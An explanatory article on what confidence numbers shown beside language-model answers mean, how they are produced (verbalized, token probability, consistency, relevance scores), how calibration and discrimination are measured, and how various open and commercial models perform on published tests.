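# Why organizations ask language models for confidence numbers, even when the numbers mean little

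## What a confidence number claims and when it means something

A confidence number is a percentage or a decimal between 0 and 1 that software shows beside an AI system's answer and presents as the chance that the answer is correct. A language model can write one when the prompt asks how sure it is (verbalized confidence). Software can also calculate one from the probabilities the model assigned to pieces of text as it wrote them (token probability), or from how often repeated answers to the same question agree (consistency score). Organizations display the number, keep it in their records, or use it to decide which answers a person should check.

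Some of these numbers carry real information about which answers are wrong. Others carry none, and on the screen the two look alike.

Suppose an insurer sorts its post with an assistant built on a language model. A policyholder writes that a pipe burst in her kitchen on 3 March, that the floor is ruined, that a plumber has replaced the pipe, and that she wants the insurer to pay for a hotel. The assistant files the letter under "water damage", writes a summary containing those four statements, and shows the number 0.92.

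### What the 0.92 is a probability of

A probability has to refer to an event that either happens or doesn't, and the screen doesn't show which one. The 0.92 could be the chance that an experienced clerk would also have chosen "water damage", the chance that the whole summary is free of mistakes, or the chance that each statement in it is right. On that last reading, if errors in the four statements were independent, the chance that all four are right would be 0.92 to the fourth power, or about 0.72. For the whole summary to have a 0.92 chance of being right, each statement would need a chance of about 0.98.

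A single figure for a mixed answer also gives the reader little to act on. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, describe a response with four claims, three of them correct. Someone who knows only that the response has a confidence of 0.7 cannot tell which sentence to trust. Their remedy is to split the text into small checkable claims and give each its own figure. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) takes the same route and writes the event out in full:

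$$v \approx \Pr(y = 1 \mid x, c)$$

Here *x* is the question, *c* is one claim in the answer, *y* equals 1 if that claim is factually correct, and *v* is the confidence number.

Commercial documentation is often looser. Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores*, which covers a product that extracts data from forms, says that a field confidence of 0.95 means the prediction is likely to be correct 19 times out of 20. It also lists separate figures for words, table cells, rows and whole tables, so a cell can score high inside a row that scores low. But the same page also describes field confidence as confidence in the *position* of the extracted value, which is a different event from the prediction being correct. ServiceNow's *Confidence scores* defines its percentage only as a measure of how reliable the product is in recommending a value for a field. The document-processing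 company LandingAI uses a score from 0 to 1, but Ragsdale's *Introducing Confidence Scores* tells customers that it "is not a probability of correctness" and that they should use it only to rank outputs from less to more certain.

Even when it is clear which event a confidence number refers to, the formula behind the number may return something other than that event's probability. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, examined two models, Jev and Laya, that choose among options supplied by the user and assign a probability to each. Between them they use three formulas for "confidence", which can give different figures for the same answer. If a model choosing among five labels for the insurer's letter assigns 0.92 to "water damage" and 0.02 to each of the other four, the simplest formula returns the top probability, 0.92. Jev rescales that probability so that an even split among the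 options scores zero, which gives (5 × 0.92 − 1) / 4 = 0.90. Laya also offers the top probability, but its "confidence" field measures how concentrated the whole distribution is, and would be about 0.76 for this letter.

Weather forecasters had this problem long before language models existed. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) points out that the forecast in its title does not specify the class of events it refers to. The researchers asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what the phrase means. New York was the only city where a majority gave the meteorologists' answer, that it rains on three out of ten days with weather like today's.

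The insurer also has to decide what counts as a correct answer. One clerk might file the letter under "water damage" and another under "accommodation costs", and there are many acceptable ways to summarize it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider this problem solved for multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics and code, where a benchmark already defines what is correct. For free text, they consider how to define both correctness and confidence an open research problem.

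### One answer and the average over many

Suppose the insurer decides that the confidence number should refer to whether the label is correct. Its clerks check 1,000 letters and find that the assistant filed 920 correctly. This 92% is the assistant's aggregate accuracy, the share of correct answers over a tested set of cases. If the software copied it beside every new letter, it would look like a confidence number but give the clerk no information about the particular letter on the screen. Much of the trouble with confidence numbers comes from confusing the two, which is easy to do because both are percentages and both concern being right.

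Microsoft reports accuracy and confidence separately. Some of its custom models receive an estimated accuracy after training, which describes how well the model reads documents similar to its training material. Each extracted field then gets its own confidence number. According to the documentation, high accuracy with low confidence suggests that the document differs from the training set. Users couldn't detect that difference from the accuracy estimate alone, because it is an aggregate figure.

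Two systems with equal accuracy can differ in value. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compare two models that are both right 90% of the time. One model's confidence drops when it errs, so its users can find the 10% of answers that are wrong, while the other model's errors look just like its correct answers.

A confidence number still describes an average. Brom asks what a user may conclude from an output such as "billing, 0.97", and answers with a statement about groups of decisions, with no guarantee for any single one. On this reading, the 0.92 on the policyholder's letter means that the assistant correctly files about 92 in 100 of the letters marked 0.92, but not that hers is one of them. Unlike aggregate accuracy, which covers all letters together, a useful confidence number sorts them into groups by how likely the assistant is to file them correctly.

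### Calibration, discrimination and how to score them

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct, so answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is the degree to which correct answers get higher confidence numbers than wrong ones. Researchers measure calibration and discrimination separately because a system can have either without the other.

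The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts answers into bins by their confidence number, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

with *n_b* answers in bin *b* and *N* in total. Circo (2026), in *How Confident are AI Classifiers About Their Own Confidence?*, supplies figures for a worked case. He gave a small OpenAI model 500 short medical notes about injuries and asked it for the injured body part and a confidence between 0 and 1. His prompt left "confidence" vague on purpose, since most applications he has seen define it even less. The last column below multiplies each gap by the bin's share of the 500 notes.

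| Confidence bin | Notes | Average confidence | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 13 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.005 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 7 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.008 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 25 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.002 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 22 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.001 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 50 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.013 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 132 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 239 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.005 |

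The contributions add up to about 0.043, an average gap of about four percentage points. Most notes are in the top two bins, where confidence and accuracy are nearly equal, which lowers the average. The gap is thirteen points for the fifty notes in the 0.7–0.8 bin. All seven notes with a confidence of about 0.45 were classified correctly, though with so few cases that may be luck. The result also depends on where the tester sets the bin edges, and Brom points out that bins with few cases push it up.

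The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence number *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A correct answer marked 0.92 scores (0.92 − 1)² = 0.0064, and a wrong one scores 0.92² = 0.8464. If nine out of ten answers marked 0.92 are right, the average score is (9 × 0.0064 + 0.8464) / 10, or about 0.090.

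The score comes from the U.S. Weather Bureau. Brier wanted to grade forecasters in a way that gave them no reason to state anything other than what they believed. Squaring the difference does this because a forecaster's expected score is best when the stated probability is the true one. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) works through ten rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The paper adds up the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so its values are double those of the formula above. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. Always forecasting a 0.3 chance of rain would have scored a worse 0.42, despite matching the frequency of rain exactly. Brier concluded that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are.

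The standard measure of discrimination alone is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence number than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties get half credit, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains, so a confidence number with no discriminating power scores 0.5 and one that discriminates perfectly scores 1.

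### The system that always reports 0.90

A hypothetical assistant files 900 of 1,000 letters correctly and shows 0.90 beside every one. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so its expected calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5. A second assistant, equally accurate, marks 800 letters 0.98 and gets 784 of them right, and marks the other 200 letters 0.58 and gets 116 of them right, so it is also perfectly calibrated.

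| | Always 0.90 | 0.98 or 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.064 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Errors a clerk finds by checking 200 letters | about 20 of 100 | 84 of 100 |

The clerk in the left-hand column can do no better than pick 200 letters at random, while the clerk in the right-hand column opens those marked 0.58. The constant 0.90 is correct as a measure of aggregate accuracy, and it would help a manager estimate how many letters will be misfiled in a month. But it is printed in place of a confidence number, and it is uninformative to someone holding a single letter.

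The Brier score does distinguish the two assistants, and a standard decomposition shows why. The score equals a calibration term, minus resolution, plus a term that depends only on how often the system is right. Resolution measures how far accuracy in each confidence group differs from overall accuracy. Both assistants have a calibration term of zero and a third term of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The assistant that always gives the same confidence has zero resolution, so its score is 0.09. The other has a resolution of 0.8 × (0.98 − 0.90)² + 0.2 × (0.58 − 0.90)², about 0.026, which accounts for its entire advantage.

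Anyone can produce a low calibration error this way. *JUCAL* (2026) describes a deliberately absurd method that replaces each confidence number with the model's overall accuracy, which reduces the error to zero but removes all information about individual cases. A milder version of this happens unintentionally. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared signals from small open models on 842 questions, about 28% of which the models got right. Recalibrated verbalized confidence had a lower calibration error than consistency scores (0.037 against 0.070), largely because it clustered near 28%. The consistency scores had twice the resolution and a better Brier score.

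Even a confidence number that ignores the answer can have a high AUROC. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates a number that depends only on how hard the question is, and it reaches a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.83. An insurer could use such a number to decide which messy letters to send to a person, but not to choose between two rival labels for the same letter, since both would get the same number.

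### Three tests

These distinctions yield three requirements for a confidence number, and a number can meet some of them while it fails others.

A confidence number passes the *event test* if it refers to the probability of a defined event and there is a rule for deciding whether that event occurred. A number for whether the label matches the one a senior clerk would assign passes, but a number for how reliable the recommendation is does not.

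The *information test* is whether the number helps to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The constant 0.90 doesn't help, because it is the same for every answer. A number can help a little or a lot, and how much is enough depends on what the organization does with it.

The *relevance test* is whether anyone has compared the number with outcomes on cases like those at hand. A check on typed letters from last year may be a poor guide to handwritten letters after a flood. In Brom's tests, good results did not always carry over to other cases. One version of Laya had a calibration error of 0.045 over all its Portuguese test requests, but 0.312 on those about dates and times. Brom also set a cut-off for Jev on English text so that answers above it would be at least 95% accurate. When he applied the same cut-off to 51 other language settings, the answers above it reached that accuracy in eight.

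People who call a confidence number "meaningless" may mean that it fails any one of these tests, and the failures call for different responses. By LandingAI's own account, its score fails the event test when read as a percentage, but it may well pass the information test as a ranking. The constant 0.90 passes the event test and can pass the relevance test, but it is no use for sorting letters. A number that works on English letters may be worthless on Portuguese ones, which is a reason to run another check rather than abandon the number.

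A confidence number can also mislead its reader through false precision, which means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence supports. If the insurer's tests show only that letters of this kind are correct somewhere between 85% and 95% of the time, "about nine in ten" is fair, but the tests don't support the second digit of "0.92".

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that researchers first described it in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, adopts a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers errors of omission and errors of commission. A clerk commits an error of omission if they overlook the hotel request because the assistant left it out of the summary, and an error of commission if they file the letter under a wrong label because the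 assistant proposed it.

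## How language models produce confidence numbers and how well these track correct answers

The 0.92 beside the policyholder's letter can come from at least four sources, and what the clerk can infer from it depends on which one the software uses.

| Source of the number | How the software could arrive at 0.92 for this letter | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | The prompt asks how sure the model is, and the model writes "92" | The model's written rating of its own answer |
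| Token probability | The model assigns "water damage" a probability of 0.92 as the next piece of text | How strongly the model favors that text over other text |
| Consistency score | The software submits the letter 25 times, and 23 runs return "water damage" | How stable the answer is |
| Score computed from something else | The letter has a similarity of 0.92 to a document in the insurer's files | How closely two texts match |

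### Verbalized confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence number is to ask the model for one. Many commercial models don't let outside software read their token probabilities, so organizations have to rely on the number the model writes. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models with a typical prompt. Each model had to rate its own chance of being right on a scale of whole numbers that ended at 100, with 50 defined as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among four options. The model had to reply in a format that software can read, such as `{"answer": "A", "probability": 75}`. An insurer would use the first field for its label and show the second on the clerk's screen.

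Other prompts use coarser scales. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026), a test on laboratory images, used five levels, from 1 for "essentially guessing" to 5 for a clear interpretation with little doubt. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a score from 0 to 10.

A model generates a confidence number as it generates any other text, so a change in the prompt's wording can alter the number or result in none at all. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested small open models on five versions of each prompt. With one paraphrase, Mistral-7B gave a readable number for only 0.2% of the items in a sentiment test, although it usually gave one under other wordings. Zhang and colleagues placed remarks such as criticism or approval before the question. Some raised the stated confidence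 without bringing it closer to the model's token probabilities. *Not One Belief* (2026) analyzed conversations and found that stated confidence changed mainly in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it changed with the number of turns rather than with the evidence.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the insurer's five labels carry the letters A to E, software can read the probability of each letter instead of asking for a number. It usually divides by the total for the permitted letters:

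$$P_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j} p_j}$$

Suppose the model gives 0.46 to A ("water damage"), 0.01 to each of the other four letters, and the remaining 0.50 to words that might open a sentence, such as "The". The raw token probability of the answer is 0.46. Dividing it by the five letters' total of 0.50 gives a normalized probability of 0.92. Vendors and researchers use both. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed the calibration error both ways for 125 combinations of model, test and prompt, and the two results differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, the error was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalized ones, for the same model and answers.

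Token probabilities work best when the answer is one item from a fixed list. The insurer's summary could be worded correctly in many ways, each with a low probability. A high probability for one sentence shows that the wording is likely, not that the claim is true.

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which creates a second difficulty. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out that if those steps already contain "the answer should be C", the probability of the letter C at the end is close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. They therefore had to treat their planned comparison of token probabilities and stated confidence across models with caution.

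In models that answer without reasoning first, token probabilities usually distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared the two in four such models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, and stated confidence had 0.51 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. In models that reason first, token probabilities had no such advantage, and stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons.

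In a hybrid method, the software shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "True". *Not One Belief* found that this probability was good at ranking correct answers above wrong ones at both points in a conversation where it was measured. It changed mainly when the user contradicted the answer by proposing a wrong alternative, and hardly at all when the user repeated the question or agreed with the answer.

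### Consistency scores

Repeated answers can differ because the software picks the model's words with some randomness. A consistency score based on ten runs can only change in steps of 0.1, and ten runs cost roughly ten times as much as one.

Free text needs an extra step, because differently worded summaries can have the same meaning. Zhang and colleagues drew five responses per question and had a second model group those with the same meaning. They then calculated semantic entropy, which is low when most of the probability falls on one meaning and high when it is spread over several.

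When a model gives the same answer on repeated runs, that is good evidence that the answer is not a random slip. Lau and colleagues gave each model three attempts at every laboratory image. The best models solved about 40% of the tasks at least once, but fewer than 17% all three times. On many tasks, then, a second attempt would have revealed that something was wrong.

Measuring agreement among repeated answers can't detect an error that the model makes every time. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, drew ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. The most frequent answer was wrong on 893 questions, including 729 on which none of the ten was right. Cacioli also reports an almost perfect AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency", but that score is based on how many of the ten samples were correct, which requires an answer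 key. An insurer with a new letter has no answer key and can only count how many samples agree.

### Scores that a vendor computes from something else

Many company assistants search the company's documents before the model answers. The search software turns the question and each stored passage into long lists of numbers and calculates how closely the lists match. Some products display this relevance score, or a figure derived from it, beside the answer.

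If the policyholder asks whether the insurer pays for a hotel, the search might find a paragraph on hotel costs with a relevance of 0.92. That paragraph could come from a policy that expired last year, which would make the answer wrong despite the close match. The search also finishes before the model starts writing, so its score can't depend on the answer. A low score may still be a useful warning, since it suggests that the files contain nothing on the subject. But a customer who has only a loose definition like ServiceNow's cannot tell whether the percentage is based on a relevance score.

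A vendor can also have a second model grade the first one's answer and state how confident it is in the grade. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared older and newer commercial models as graders of whether a text is faithful to its source. The newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave verdicts that were more consistent with their stated confidence, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

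### What happens inside the model

When a prompt asks a model for its confidence, the model may make up a number that has no connection to how it reached the answer. Researchers can test this in open models because they can read and change the internal values while the model runs.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how models produce confidence ratings, mainly using Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized model from Google, where the researchers work. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, and a request for a confidence rating. A language model processes text from left to right, so at the line break it has not yet reached the request. The researchers found a confidence signal there anyway. When they copied the internal values at the line break from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence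 fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying in the other direction raised it.

They then blocked access to the question and the answer from the position where the model writes its rating. About 10% of the ratings changed, no more than when they cut off an irrelevant position. Blocking that position's access to the line break changed up to 21%. The model therefore seems to form its assessment while it produces the answer, store it just after the answer, and read it out later. Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, whereas the internal values after the answer explained 38%, so stated confidence is more than a restatement of token probability. It was moderately useful in this model, with an AUROC of 0.71.

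But what is it an assessment of? Kumaran's later experiment took eight models, four of which reason before answering. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence. In a separate step, which the first prompts had not mentioned, the model saw its answer again and had to choose between showing it to a fictitious user and replying "I don't know". The same confidence number could now serve as a predictor of two things: whether the answer was correct, and whether the model would commit to it. Kumaran took the difference:

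$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{commitment}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and scale, the difference averaged +0.16. For token probabilities it was indistinguishable from zero.

Stated confidence would predict whether a model withholds an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct, even if it were purely an estimate of correctness. For example, if a model withholds every answer it rates below 60, its ratings predict withholding perfectly, however poorly they predict correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that answer immediately, the remainder still predicted whether the model committed to an answer (median AUROC 0.64) but no longer predicted correctness (0.49). This is fairly strong evidence that stated confidence in those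 models reflects more than an estimate of correctness. The evidence is weaker for reasoning models, because the test uses token probabilities as a proxy for the evidence about correctness, and they are a poor proxy in those models.

Commitment and correctness are related, since every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones on every question set. On Kumaran's account, the clerk could treat the 0.92 as a fair guide to whether the model would keep the label "water damage" if given the option to withdraw it, but a poorer guide to whether the label is right.

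In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied the same separation geometrically in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model every question 50 times to measure how often it answered correctly. They then looked for a direction, a weighted combination of the model's internal values, that predicted this success rate. In Qwen2.5-7B they found one with a correlation of 0.80, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence. A second direction predicted the confidence the model would state. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

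This result has limited significance because a model of this size has thousands of internal values at each step, and two unrelated directions in a space with that many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. It shows that the model has no built-in alignment between the confidence and accuracy signals, but they can still be correlated over a set of questions. More worryingly, the relationship changed with the prompt. The two directions partly agreed, with a cosine of up to +0.26, when the model rated its chances without solving the problem, but they pointed against each other, with a cosine as low as −0.63, when it solved the problem and rated itself in the same response. Most business software requests the answer and the number together because that takes only one call to the model.

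Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched two models with 3 billion parameters for the parts that push the stated number up. They selected cases where the model had given a wrong answer with high confidence, and where replacing that answer with the correct one made a high number less likely. In these cases, disabling 3,000 of more than half a million internal connections removed about three quarters of the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. Many of the same parts were involved across different question sets, so the overconfidence looks like a stable feature of these models.

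Kumaran's commitment test also covered commercial models such as GPT-4o, but the experiments on internal values needed open models, most of them small. Nobody outside the leading laboratories can repeat those experiments on the strongest commercial systems, and it is unknown whether the same mechanisms operate there. Outsiders can still compare the confidence numbers these systems give with how often their answers are correct.

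### Small open models

Companies use models with 1 to 8 billion parameters because they are cheap and can run on local machines, but these models have the worst confidence numbers. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five of them on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. The models answered between 16% and 29% of the questions correctly. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points higher than their token probabilities on the same questions. On four easier tests, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities.

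In Cacioli's baseline test, Gemma 3 4B answered 57% of 1,000 trivia questions correctly, but 97.7% of its confidence scores were at the top of the scale. The scores separated correct answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.554. The model contained information about which answers were wrong, but almost none of it was reflected in the scores a user would see. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens reached an AUROC of 0.701, and a simple formula applied to its internal values reached 0.837.

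Zhang and colleagues ran a broader study of 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. When they averaged over whole tests, stated confidence and token-based confidence were moderately correlated (0.48). For individual answers, the average correlation was only 0.135. Someone comparing models on a dashboard might see the first figure and conclude that the confidence numbers are sound, but the clerk works with individual answers, where the correlation is much weaker.

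Their study also separates base models, trained only to predict text, from instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Nearly all commercial assistants are instruction-tuned. For stated confidence, the instruction-tuned models had a calibration error of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for the base models.

### Larger models from 2024 and 2025

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, fixing the planned analyses before they saw the results. They tested 11 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. Overall, the models' stated confidence was 88%, and 79% of their answers were correct.

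This average combines two opposite errors. On logic problems from the law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%, the models were overconfident. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest were underconfident. Psychologists have known about the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

LifeEval is a test that varies the difficulty of its questions without changing anything else. It gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability for any guess. The models' stated probabilities averaged 34.2% for a margin of one year, where the real figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a margin of twenty years, where the real figure was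 92.0%.

| Model | Average real probability | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Numbers that are multiples of 5% | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 18% | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 29% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 100% | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 100% | 1.00 |

The slope in the last column shows how much overconfidence grows as the questions get harder. Suppose a model always makes the best possible guess but states the same confidence *c* every time. If difficulty *d* is one minus the best achievable probability of being right, the model's overconfidence is *c* − (1 − *d*), which has a slope of 1. A model whose stated confidence falls exactly as fast as its chance of being right has a slope of 0. Claude Haiku 3 guessed about as well as the other models in the table,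 but its stated confidence was nearly the same whether the margin was one year or twenty.

The first two models in the table reason before they answer, and the other two don't. Across all eleven models, the correlation between stated and real probability on LifeEval averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. LifeEval may overstate the reasoning models' advantage, because each question gives the margin of error, and a model that reasons can estimate the probability from a life table it has seen in training. Unlike these questions, the insurer's letters don't come with a stated level of difficulty.

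### Frontier models in 2026

ConfidenceBench, the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, consists of 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions of four kinds: spatial puzzles, calculations where one slip produces a plausible wrong answer, questions about exact words in well-known books, and questions that only someone who was present could answer, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered the whole set three times.

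Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the fifteen models did worse.

A score of 0.1875 is an odd baseline for a model that is right most of the time. A more informative baseline is the score from always reporting the model's own accuracy as its confidence, like the assistant that always reports 0.90. If accuracy is *a*, that score is *a*(1 − *a*). The last column below applies this formula to the published accuracies.

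| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score of a constant equal to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

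On this comparison, the confidence numbers from Claude Opus 4.6 add a lot. Those from Gemini 3.1 Pro add less, and its good score is due more to its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 doesn't meet the researchers' standard, but its numbers are still better than a constant. A user who ignored Gemini 2.5 Pro's individual numbers and assumed that each answer had about a 69% chance of being right would have scored just as well. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the same approach would have scored much better than the model's own numbers. That model was among the newest in the test, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee useful confidence numbers.

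Within each model family, the larger version scored better, and GPT-5 scored better at its standard and high reasoning settings than at its low one. The results are also evidence against applying findings from small models to large ones. The ConfidenceBench prompt asks for the answer and the confidence number in one response. That arrangement put the two signals in conflict in Miao and Ungar's experiment, but the best large models performed well with it.

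The mixture of questions probably makes the models look better, though. A model that gives low numbers to every question about a kiosk and high numbers to every calculation will look discerning, even if it can't tell its good calculations from its bad ones. ConfidenceBench therefore shows that the best models can recognize a kind of question they are likely to get wrong. It gives less evidence of whether they can find one error among many similar cases, such as a misfiled letter.

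VIALS is closer to that situation, because its 161 questions are about images that laboratory scientists work with, such as blots, cell counts and plasmid maps. Even the best models answering from the image alone, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, got only 26.5% correct. Lau and colleagues collected self-ratings on a five-point scale from nine models, and seven used the lower part of the scale often enough for a comparison. Answers rated 4 or 5 were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than answers rated 3 or below. But the prompt defines a 4 as "likely correct", and no model was right on more than 30% of the answers it rated 4 or 5.

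### Scores that crowd at the top

A model that gives nearly every answer a high number is much like the assistant that always reports 0.90. This clustering is extreme in small models, as Cacioli's 97.7% shows, but it also occurs in larger ones. In Kumaran's tests, Gemma 4 31B stated exactly 100 for more than 98% of its MMLU-Pro answers. In VIALS, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5 rated more than 96% of their answers 4 or 5.

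*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol on questions where the relevant evidence was buried in other material. The model gave a confidence of 90 or more for 118 of its 123 answers. These confidence numbers averaged 98.4, but only 81.4% of the answers were correct. Of the five answers with confidence below 90, only one was correct. A low number was therefore a useful warning, but low numbers were so rare that they accompanied only 4 of the 26 errors. Claude Fable 5's confidence numbers were spread more widely over the scale.

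A milder form of clustering is rounding to multiples of 5%. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the numbers from models that don't reason first were multiples of 5%, as were 61.1% of those from reasoning models, compared with fewer than 1% of token probabilities. People round in the same way when they state how sure they are, and the models have learned from human text. A screen that shows such a number as "95.0%" adds a decimal place that the model didn't give.

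Zhang and colleagues found that models with more varied confidence scores preserved more of the ranking in their token probabilities, but those scores could still all be far too high.

### Guessing rates are not calibration

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" that is easy to mistake for a measure of confidence. The rate comes from its AA-Omniscience test, which asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. It is the share of questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all the questions it didn't answer correctly.

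This calculation doesn't use confidence numbers. A model that answered every question and gave each guess a low but accurate probability would have a rate of 100% despite being perfectly calibrated. The rate could also be very low for a model with useless confidence numbers, such as one that declined whenever it was unsure and gave 99% confidence for every answer.

The rate also doesn't measure what share of a model's answers are wrong, because it leaves out the questions the model got right. Suppose two models are each asked 1,000 questions. The first answers 800 correctly and 60% of the other 200 incorrectly, so 120 of its 920 answers are wrong, or 13%. The second answers 400 correctly and 10% of the other 600 incorrectly, so 60 of its 460 answers are wrong, also 13%. The first model's rate is six times the second's, but their answers are equally likely to be wrong.

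The rate measures how often a model answers when "I don't know" would have been better. An organization needs to know this if it relies on the model to decline, but to sort the answers it receives, it needs a measure of discrimination.

### Where the numbers pass the information test

A confidence number can be badly wrong as a percentage and still help rank answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated as at least 50% likely to be within its reach, with a probability for each. The same model family then attempted them. Of the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, it resolved nine, with proofs that a computer checked. Its average stated probability was 0.617, but its success rate was 0.103. Yet the AUROC was 0.714, meaning that the conjectures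 it resolved tended to have higher numbers than those it didn't. It resolved four of the 17 conjectures with the highest numbers and five of the other 70. These numbers were forecasts made before any answer existed, and several of the nine successes used the same argument, so the AUROC rests on very few independent cases. Reading "90%" literally would have badly misled a mathematician, but one with limited time would still have done better to start at the top of the list than to pick at random.

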